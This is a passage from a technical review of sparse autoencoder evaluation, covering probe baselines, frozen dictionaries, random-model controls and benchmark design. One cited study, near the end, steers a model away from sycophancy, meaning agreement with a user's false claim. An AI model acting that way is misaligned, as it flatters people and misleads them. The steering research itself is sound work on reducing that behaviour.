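One result seems to favour the SAE, but only on part of the test set. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than the raw-activation probe. On the whole test set, all three agreed with the vote about equally often, so the latent must have done worse than the raw-activation probe on the undisputed sentences. For example, if two classifiers each agree with the vote on 70% of all sentences, but on 60% and 30% of the disputed ones, they must agree with it on 73% and 83% of the rest. The raw-activation probe had learned the dataset's labels more closely, including the wrong ones, while the latent was less affected by the errors but made more mistakes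 of its own.

### How pooling changed the winner

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest value across all tokens in the text, and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations. Taking the maximum suits latents much better than raw coordinates, even though both were treated the same way.

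Suppose activations have two coordinates and the concept's strength is h₁ − h₂. One text has tokens (2, 0) and (2, 2), so the concept has strength 2 at the first token. Another has tokens (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the concept is absent from both tokens. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (2, 2) for both texts, so no classifier using these maxima can tell the texts apart. An SAE latent with the value ReLU(h₁ − h₂) has a maximum of 2 on the first text and 0 on the second. The maximum works for the latent because the SAE has already combined the coordinates at each token.

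Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline for raw activations, which learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t. Training adjusts the vector q, which determines each token's weight, and the vector v, which determines what the probe reads from each token. The weights add up to one. For example, if h · v is 0, 3 and 0 for three tokens and h · q is 0, 2 and 0, the middle token gets a weight of e²/(e² + 2) = 0.79 and the score is about 2.4. Averaging the tokens equally would give 1, and a last-token probe would give 0.

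With this baseline, the apparent success of pooled SAE probes shrank by more than half:

| SAE probes use | Baselines use | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% of tasks |
| highest value over all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or all tokens, by validation score | last token or attention pooling, by validation score | 8.7% |

Comparing pooled SAE probes only with a last-token baseline on raw activations would often have made SAEs look better than raw activations. On a hate-speech task, for example, the last-token baseline had an AUROC of 0.722 and the best pooled SAE probe 0.788, but attention pooling on raw activations reached 0.812. On a task about whether a place is in Manhattan, the three scores were 0.780, 0.805 and 0.872.

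These percentages come from few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 tasks, but their published scores cover 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. A win can also be negligible, as on tweets expressing happiness, where the best pooled SAE probe scored 0.853 and attention pooling scored 0.851.

The final comparison isn't fully matched either, because only the raw activations got attention pooling. The same formula would work on latents, with zₜ in place of hₜ, and might let SAE probes regain some tasks. The experiment shows that much of the 19.6% was due to a weak baseline, but it doesn't show how often SAE probes would win if both sides had the best available pooling.

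### A positive result with a last-token baseline

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs. They worked with three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set totals above 1 to one and the rest to zero, and trained a logistic regression on the whole dictionary. On toxic text, this classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations.

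The raw-activation probe used only the last token, so the comparison resembles the second row of the table above. The SAE classifier also had far more inputs, from 16,000 to 131,000, and the threshold made it nonlinear. The threshold applies to a sum, so text length can also affect the result. A latent with a value of 0.3 on each active token passes the threshold after four of them, which is more likely in a long text. If toxic and harmless texts differ in length, the SAE classifier can use that difference. Gallifant and colleagues included a TF-IDF classifier, which the SAE classifier often beat, so the SAE classifier was probably not relying on word counts alone.

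The SAE's lead also depended on how the researchers summarised their results. Across languages, layers and models, using the whole dictionary gave the highest peak scores, but using only 10 to 50 latents, chosen by their difference in mean activation, gave higher scores on average. The peak is the best of many configurations, so it has the same bias as choosing a method by its test score.

Both studies examined pooling, so Lamsiyah and colleagues warn in their October 2026 survey against explaining their disagreement by saying that only one of them pooled tokens. The studies differ in their tasks, how many latents they used, how they scored the classifiers and whether they applied a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a threshold of 1 and found that it made SAE probes worse, but they applied it to each latent's highest value, not to the sum. A latent that is often weakly active can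 pass a threshold on the sum but fail one on its highest value, so this wasn't an exact replication.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend finding the cause by holding the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget constant while varying the pooling, the choice of latents and the strength of the classifier. Gallifant and colleagues' result is good evidence that pooled SAE latents are useful for classification, but until someone runs these tests, it is weak evidence that they are better than raw activations, because nobody pooled the raw activations across the text in the same way.

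### Lost information or no single latent

Many comparisons put a probe on the full activation against the single best latent. If the latent does much worse, the dictionary may have lost the information about the concept. Or it may have kept the information but spread it over several latents, so that none of them isolates the concept. A probe on all the latents separates the two explanations. If R is the score of the raw-activation probe, A the score of the probe on all latents and S the score of the best single latent, then

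R − S = (R − A) + (A − S)

The first difference is how much performance the classifier loses when it works from latents, and the second is how much it loses when it is limited to a single latent.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured all three. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its trunk processes a protein's sequence, and its diffusion module then generates the positions of the protein's atoms. The researchers tested whether activations show which residues (the units of a protein chain) lie in a helix, a strand or a coil, three common local shapes.

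At the trunk's output, the raw-activation probe had a higher F1 than the best single latent, with 0.85 against 0.73 for helices and 0.82 against 0.51 for strands. But a probe on all 2,048 latents recovered about 97% of the raw probe's performance in the trunk. If that average holds for strands, the probe on all latents would have an F1 of about 0.80 for them. Only about 0.02 of the 0.31 gap would then come from the move to latents, and 0.29 would come from the lack of a single latent for strands.

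In the diffusion module, the probe on all latents recovered about 82%, so more of the information was lost or harder for a linear probe to read. The researchers could not have found this difference between the two parts of the model from the single-latent scores alone.

Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the gap in the trunk. Jedryszek and colleagues used the same fixed penalty for both probes and didn't search for better settings. They chose each best latent on the same proteins they used to score it, which inflates its score, but they tested the probes on proteins held out from training.

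Some concepts did have a good latent of their own. The best latent for an amino acid's identity had an F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.36 for the best single raw coordinate. But across all the concepts in the trunk, the best latent beat the best raw coordinate by only about 0.03 on average.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) reports the same gap between probes and single latents in PolarBERT, a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in the IceCube detector. A linear probe on PolarBERT's final activations predicted the size of the model's error with an AUROC of 0.925, but none of the 1,024 latents passed the paper's tests for representing that error. Probes could also partly predict the shape of an event's light pattern, with R² values of 0.46 to 0.65, but again no single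 latent passed.

The dictionary reproduced 99.4% of the variance in the activations. Replacing the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions moved the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when the mean activation was used instead. However, a concept that accounts for very little variance could still be lost in the missing 0.6%. A probe on all latents would test more directly whether a particular concept has survived.

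The tests were also stricter for latents than for probes. A latent had to keep its score when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared events with similar brightness, number of pulses and other nuisance variables. The probe's score of 0.925 was measured on held-out events without this matching, and might fall with it. The difference in tests may therefore explain part of the contrast between the probe and the latents.

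The results also depended on the layer. The final layer had no valid latent for an event's depth in the detector, but a dictionary trained on the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.986. Searching only the final layer would have suggested that SAEs can't isolate depth in this model.

A probe on all latents has one weakness as a baseline. With 131,000 latents and a thousand training texts it can easily overfit, and its low score would then look like lost information. A probe on the rebuilt activation ĥ, which also helps to interpret control tasks, is no more prone to this than the raw-activation probe. Since ĥ = Dz + c, any linear probe w on ĥ is also a linear probe on the latents:

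w · ĥ = (Dᵀw) · z + w · c

The latents must therefore contain at least as much linearly readable information as ĥ. If a probe does well on ĥ and badly on z, the fault lies with the classifier, and a stronger penalty may fix it. The full comparison uses the same texts, labels and tuning budget for each of these inputs:

| Input to the classifier | What a drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|
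| Raw activation h | (starting point) |
| Rebuilt activation ĥ | The SAE lost the information or made it harder to read. |
| All latents | The classifier is overfitting. |
| Best k latents, for several values of k | The concept is spread over more than k latents. |
| Best single latent | No latent isolates the concept. |

The importance of a drop in the last two rows depends on the claim. A strand detector can use fifty latents without any trouble, but the claim that the SAE has found "the strand feature" requires one latent, or a small group with a clear description, to account for most of the classifier's performance.

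### Matching the layer and the size of an edit

In steering, which uses no classifier, the layer and the strength of the edit can decide the result in the same way. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations at layer 20 and 42.3 on SAE latents at layer 25. Layer 20 was one of the five layers with SAEs, so a comparison at the same layer was possible.

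The gap is surprising once we write out the SAE edit. Let Δ be the difference in mean latent values between two languages and α the strength. Gurgurov and colleagues added αΔ/‖Δ‖ to the latents, decoded the result and put back the SAE's reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The edited activation is then

h′ = ĥ + α DΔ/‖Δ‖ + (h − ĥ) = h + α DΔ/‖Δ‖

The reconstruction error of the individual activation cancels out, so the edit just adds a vector. As shown earlier, this vector points along DΔ, the difference-in-means of the reconstructed activations. If the raw and SAE edits were made at the same layer and had the same length, they would differ only because of the SAE's error in reconstructing the average difference between the languages.

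The lengths probably differed too. The published settings give both methods a strength of 5, although according to the paper's text, the SAE did best at 15. A step of length 5 in the latents also doesn't necessarily move the activation by 5. If split equally between two latents whose directions are 120° apart, it moves the activation by only 3.5.

The separate parts of the score are consistent with the SAE edit being too weak. It produced the target language only 29.5% of the time, against 83.5% for raw activations, but its answers were still fairly relevant, scoring 74.3 against 85.5. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the SAE's training data may have covered some languages poorly. That would help explain why the SAE scored 85.4 for Chinese and 10.0 for Japanese, though some languages may also need a stronger edit than others.

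Researchers could separate these explanations by running both methods at layer 20, scaling both edits to the same length in activation space, and choosing that length using separate questions. A large remaining gap would be good evidence that the dictionary represents the differences between languages poorly.

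## What a large dictionary scores by chance

Even when two methods use equally strong classifiers, one may try more candidates than the other. Difference-in-means gives one direction per concept, while a search through an SAE can pick the best of many thousands of latents. Some latents will fit the labels by luck, and others will correlate with the concept for reasons unrelated to SAE training. Researchers can measure both effects by running the same search on something random.

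### The best of 16,384 meaningless latents

Suppose a latent's values have nothing to do with sentiment. With n₊ positive texts, n₋ negative texts and no ties, its AUROC averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

sd = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

For 72 positive and 72 negative texts, the size of AxBench's training sets, the standard deviation of a meaningless latent's AUROC is √(145/62,208), or about 0.048. A single meaningless latent therefore has an AUROC above 0.6 only about 2% of the time. But the highest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about four standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,384 meaningless latents would have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 4 × 0.048 = 0.69 on the texts used to select it.

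This figure rises slowly with the size of the dictionary, to about 0.71 for 131,072 latents and 0.73 for a million. The number of labelled texts matters much more. With ten positive and ten negative texts, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten rank highest, so a meaningless latent has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking every positive text above every negative one. A dictionary of a million such latents would contain about five that separate the classes perfectly.

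The calculation assumes that the latents are independent and that no two texts tie, and real latents violate both assumptions. Latents with similar directions have similar values, so they offer fewer separate chances of a lucky fit than the same number of independent latents would. Latents are also zero on many texts, and these ties lower the maximum. A latent that is active on only 14 of the 144 texts can't score above 0.597, even if all 14 are positive. The figure of 0.69 is therefore a rough upper guide for a dictionary of this size.

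Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search each time, as for a control task, avoids both assumptions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example using the difference in a latent's mean activation between two sets of prompts. With the real labels, the largest difference for any latent was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never came close to the real value. The comparison is fair because the value for each shuffle is also the largest across all latents.

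### Why fresh test texts are not enough

A latent selected only because it scored well by chance has an AUROC of about 0.5 on independent texts. Latents selected using labels averaged 0.917 on AxBench's test texts, so chance can't explain that result.

Fresh texts don't remove a different advantage of large dictionaries. If a model's activations differ between positive and negative reviews, most random directions will pick up a little of that difference, and it will still be there in new reviews. Suppose the two classes are five standard deviations apart along the concept's own direction, and that activations vary equally in all directions. A direction with cosine c to the concept's direction then has

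AUROC = Φ(5c / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The concept's own direction, with c = 1, separates the classes almost perfectly. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the concept, in one direction or the other. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09, which gives an AUROC of 0.63 on a test set of any size.

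Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which can greatly raise the scores of random directions. Suppose the difference between the classes and all the other variation lay within 50 of the 2,304 dimensions. Only the part of a random direction inside those 50 dimensions would then affect its score. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the concept within those dimensions, and an AUROC of about 0.97. Researchers don't know in advance how closely a given concept resembles this case, so they have to measure the score of a random dictionary on the same activations and texts.

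### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in February 2026 with *frozen dictionaries*, which are SAEs whose directions or activation patterns stay at or near random values while the rest is trained. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. They built three versions:

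- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activation. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder is free to learn.

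They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of web text, with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. They used several SAE designs, but the results below are for BatchTopK on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens, here an average of 160 per token.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
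|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing accuracy, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures reconstruction. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. For probing, Korznikov and colleagues chose latents by their difference in mean activation and trained a linear probe on them to detect concepts such as sentiment, professions, programming languages and news topics. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test.

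RAVEL tests causal editing by checking whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, the researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.66 on probing. The near match on auto-interpretability also came from the soft-frozen decoder, whose average is given as 0.88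 in the body of the paper. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

Subtracting the score of a trivial method makes the differences clearer. On probing with one latent, the trained SAE scores 0.221 above guessing and the frozen decoder 0.192, so the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's gain. The frozen encoder achieves 62%. In layer 19, where trained latents are better probes, the frozen decoder's share falls to 75%. Most of a single latent's gain on this test therefore doesn't depend on the directions the SAE learned. A researcher who compared a supervised method with only the trained SAE would wrongly credit dictionary learning with the whole gain.

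In causal editing, a method that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for never changing the target fact and 1 for always preserving the other facts. In layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.220 above this baseline, the frozen encoder 0.141 and the frozen decoder only 0.054. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the frozen versions 0.491 to 0.509, and scores in Llama were similarly low. Ties at this level are weak evidence that random directions edit as well as learned ones, because the trained SAE hardly did better than no edit.

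The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also too strong statistically. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure, covering two SAE designs, three layers and five frozen versions. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on causal editing. With three training runs per version, many of the remaining gaps may have been too small to detect.

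### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, so it matters how much it is able to learn. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a useful learned direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

also has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine is 0.8 with r, as the constraint requires, and 0.6 with f. A typical random direction in this space has a cosine of about 0.02 with f, so the soft-frozen latent can be some 30 times closer to the learned direction than chance would put it. A latent that happens to start at a cosine of 0.09 can reach about 0.67.

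The part of d along r probably does little harm, since a random direction is nearly at right angles to most of the features the model uses. A latent with this direction could therefore have much of the effect of one that points exactly along f, if its values were larger to compensate.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions can't find real features. They calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen latent therefore almost certainly can't point exactly along a chosen feature, but it may still be useful for representing that feature, because it can easily reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

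They also tried tighter limits. For each limit, the next table includes the largest cosine that a learned direction can have with a direction at right angles to its start. The last row is the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, like the starting directions of the soft-frozen versions.

| Required cosine with the random start | Largest possible cosine with f | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
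|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues note that the probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, and take this as a sign that the measures are insensitive to what the SAE has learned. The last row suggests another explanation for causal editing. Removing the remaining freedom lowers the editing score by 0.119, more than twice as much as tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 does, and reduces the explained variance by over a third. Even a cosine of 0.31 seems to be enough for learning to have a large effect.

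On probing, by contrast, the frozen decoder scored slightly higher than any of the soft-frozen versions, although the differences are within the variation between runs. This makes sense because a probe uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was trained in every row of the table. The same reasoning applies to auto-interpretability, which depends on when a latent is active. The frozen encoder is therefore the strictest of the three baselines for both measures, and it scores lowest on probing with one latent. The frozen decoder is the better test for causal editing, which writes latents back into the model through the decoder.

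The scores also depend on how researchers draw the random directions. In the earlier table, the frozen decoder's directions follow the covariance of real activations, so they favour the dimensions in which activations vary most. This raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 and its probing accuracy from 0.669 to 0.692. Such a dictionary contains information about the activations but none about concepts, so it is a good baseline for a claim that the SAE has found meaningful features.

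### A test with planted features

Frozen dictionaries show how well an SAE can score without learned directions, but not whether the trained SAE found the right ones, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Some features were common, while the rarest were active in about three of every million samples. Each SAE had 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

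Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, with an explained variance of 0.71. BatchTopK found 297 features and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent, found 225. Almost all of these were among the most common features. When every feature was equally common, both designs found three features, with an explained variance of 0.67. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features that produced the data.

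The low recovery rates are harder to apply to language models, because the synthetic space has many active features for its 100 dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1, so 20 active features add interference of roughly √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to the reading along any one direction, where an active feature contributes about 1. In 2,304 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.09 with 20 active features and 0.26 with 160.

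The SAE design also made a large difference. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.825 for TopK SAEs with 100 active latents, 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. TopK had also been the exception in the test with 3,200 features. But on real activations, frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained version, so Korznikov and colleagues doubt that its success on synthetic data carries over.

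The paper attributes the problem mostly to the measures, concluding that current evaluations are insufficient to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It describes the work as "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm", but also says that present SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, which the frozen baselines alone can't establish. It recommends training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reading the gaps separately for each measure, rather than as an overall pass or fail.

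*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how such a baseline can expose a misleading measure. The study checks each latent of an SAE trained on vectors that describe places on Earth against 20 groups of concepts, such as types of landform. A latent counts as aligned with a group if it separates places in that group from others with an AUROC of at least 0.65 in either direction. In a frozen-decoder SAE, whose dictionary consists of random directions, nearly nine in ten latents were aligned with one group or none. A similar result for a trained dictionary is therefore not evidence that each latent stands for a single concept. The paper notes that a latent that matches no group may represent a concept missing from the list, or nothing that a reader could name.

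### SAEs on untrained transformers

A frozen dictionary randomises the SAE but keeps the activations of a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. If these SAEs also have interpretable latents, a high auto-interpretability score is poor evidence that the latents represent something the model learned.

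They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | all weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Re-randomised throughout | all weights, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model |
| Step 0 | all weights, as they were before the original training began |
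| Noise control | the vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a description of each. The same model was then given excerpts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. These judgments were scored by AUROC. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores in every layer examined, while the noise control was near chance. In smaller models such as Pythia-70m, the randomised versions scored lower relative to the trained ones. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar between the trained and randomised versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in two of the models.

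The noise control helps to explain why. A network with random weights still gives the word "small" the same starting vector each time, and later layers transform that vector consistently. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "small", and the description "the word small" predicts that latent's activity very well. In the noise control, the word gets a new vector each time it appears, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

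Heap and colleagues describe a simple way random layers can preserve such features. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active, but their directions are now the columns of WD. Real transformer layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments with a small random network, the outputs remained sparse and sometimes became easier to describe with few latents. An SAE on a random model may therefore be correctly describing structure that comes from the text.

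The trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i, across the excerpts that activate it most. A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

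The noise control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions, so high entropy alone doesn't make a latent meaningful. The trained model stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. For example, a latent in layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model was described as economic concepts and development, although its strongest examples all contained the word "Development". In randomised models, latents that responded to many tokens usually had poor descriptions.

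An average over all latents hides this difference because single-token latents are common and easy to describe. In AxBench's terms, an SAE trained on a random model could do well on a concept like "the word trainers" but fail on sarcasm. The choice of concepts therefore affects how much a comparison with random models can show.

In other settings, random models are easy to tell from trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transformers in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single rare tokens the way many word meanings do. Bricken and colleagues had also found that auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Like Korznikov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues direct their criticism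 at the measures, and they state that SAEs on trained models may capture more than those on random models.

### Matching tests for supervised directions

If only the SAE has to beat a random baseline, the comparison is unfair in the other direction. Probes and difference-in-means need equivalent tests, and each one should randomise the same thing on both sides:

| What is random | Test for an SAE | Test for a supervised method | What a high random score suggests |
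|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | repeat the search for a latent | refit the direction | The method can fit labels by luck, or information is leaking. |
| Directions | search a frozen dictionary | score random directions | Many directions pick up the concept. |
| The model's weights | train an SAE on the random model | train a probe on the random model | The input text already supplies the information. |

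Shuffling the training labels is the simplest test. In *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a model of chemical structures, probes trained on shuffled labels had an R² (the share of the variation in a property that the probe predicts) of about zero on test data, as they should. This result rules out some errors in the pipeline, but the test is easier to pass than a control task.

Shuffling can also destroy structure that the test should keep. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve physics equations, whose concepts vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffled values jump from one point to the next, so every smooth concept easily scored higher than the shuffled baseline. The researchers instead built their baseline by running the same analysis on untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, with a separate SAE and probes for each. A concept passed only if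 its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the scores from these networks. The same problem can arise in text if researchers shuffle labels token by token, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations. They should shuffle the labels of whole texts instead.

Random directions can be too weak a test for a similar reason. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that the result depends strongly on how researchers draw them. The study used difference-in-means on 128 pairs of texts to steer Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, and compared the effect with that of three sets of 320 random directions. It scaled all directions to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real direction had an average effect of 4.23.

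| Random directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions that beat 4.23 | Directions with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn evenly from the whole space | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Drawn from the eight main axes of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Computed with the labels of random pairs swapped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real direction looks exceptional compared with directions drawn from the whole space, but random directions along the main axes of variation come much closer to it. With swapped labels, the real direction missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance (its adjusted p-value was 0.016, and the threshold was 0.01).

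But directions with swapped labels have the same weakness as the soft-frozen decoder, since they can stay close to the direction they are used to test. If all the pairs differed by exactly the same vector, swapping some labels could only shorten or reverse the average difference, so after rescaling, every random direction would be the real one or its opposite. All four random directions that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 or more with it.

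Luo and colleagues give a formula for predicting this overlap. Let dᵢ be the difference in activation within pair i, and u the real direction, scaled to length one. The standard deviation of the cosine between the real and random directions is approximately

A = √(mean of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

In this experiment, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The standard deviation for directions drawn evenly from the whole space was 0.014. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't by itself make the test stricter. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result, and doing so would be equally useful for soft-frozen dictionaries.

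The baseline also has to come from a search over as many candidates as the method's. A researcher can fairly compare a single difference-in-means direction with one random direction, but has to compare the best of 73,728 latents with the best of 73,728 random directions, chosen with the same labels. If the baseline is an average random direction instead, the latent's lead includes the gain from picking the best of many candidates.

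Probes on untrained models can undermine even familiar results. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained linear probes to detect sentiment in 1,000 movie-review sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, and computed

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random models)

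The smallest possible value here is 1/101, or about 0.01. The trained model's probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random models in any layer. This is probably because averaging a random network's activations over a sentence gives something like a compressed word count, and words alone predict sentiment well. The gap between the trained and random models grew in later layers, so more data might have revealed a difference.

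On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers of the trained BERT beat the random models. The result was clearer in a test on place names, where the researchers kept Pythia-160m's trained token vectors, randomised the other layers, and used probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the trained model's score was therefore already available from the token vectors, though all of it would count as evidence of a map inside the model if the baseline were guessing.

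## How the benchmark decides the winner

Two researchers can use the same methods, labels and random baselines and still pick different winners because they chose different benchmarks. Suppose an SAE has one latent for praise of acting and another for praise of soundtracks, but none for positive sentiment in general. The SAE loses to difference-in-means if the benchmark's concept is "positive sentiment", but the two may tie if it is "praise of soundtracks". If the benchmark instead tests whether a method can discover that reviewers praise soundtracks, difference-in-means can't be used, because it needs examples already labeled for that concept.

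### Six choices

| Choice | Tends to favour supervised methods | Tends to favour SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | labels that people fixed beforehand | names of existing latents |
| Test texts | texts that a language model wrote to fit the label | ordinary text, like the SAE's training data |
| What may represent a concept | one latent | a group of latents |
| Negative examples | the same kind as in the training set | near misses that appear only in the test |
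| Judge model | gives credit only for the exact label | gives credit for related content |
| Task | detection | steering, with latents chosen by their effect on the output |

A supervised direction follows the boundaries of the benchmark's label because it was fitted to examples of that label, whereas an SAE's latents follow whatever boundaries helped to reconstruct activations. Scoring groups of latents avoids lowering an SAE's score for dividing a concept differently, but choosing the group then requires labels.

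The number of latents a test switches off can also change which SAE wins. Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. One of its tests trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then switches off the latents most closely tied to one class and checks whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the others. The SAEs ranked differently when few latents were switched off than when many were. With 500 switched off, scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

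Supervised methods can use shortcuts when the texts are generated and the negatives are familiar, as the word counter did on AxBench. Near misses that appear only in the test remove this advantage. A strict judge matters most in steering, where a latent may produce something close to its label that doesn't match it. For example, the latent labeled "cavalry" produced a hungry horse.

The last row is the least certain. Probes have an advantage in detection because they are trained on it directly. In steering, neither family consistently does better. Difference-in-means beat SAE latents on AxBench, but groups of latents beat it on sentiment in Llama-2-7B.

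### A supervised dictionary as the reference

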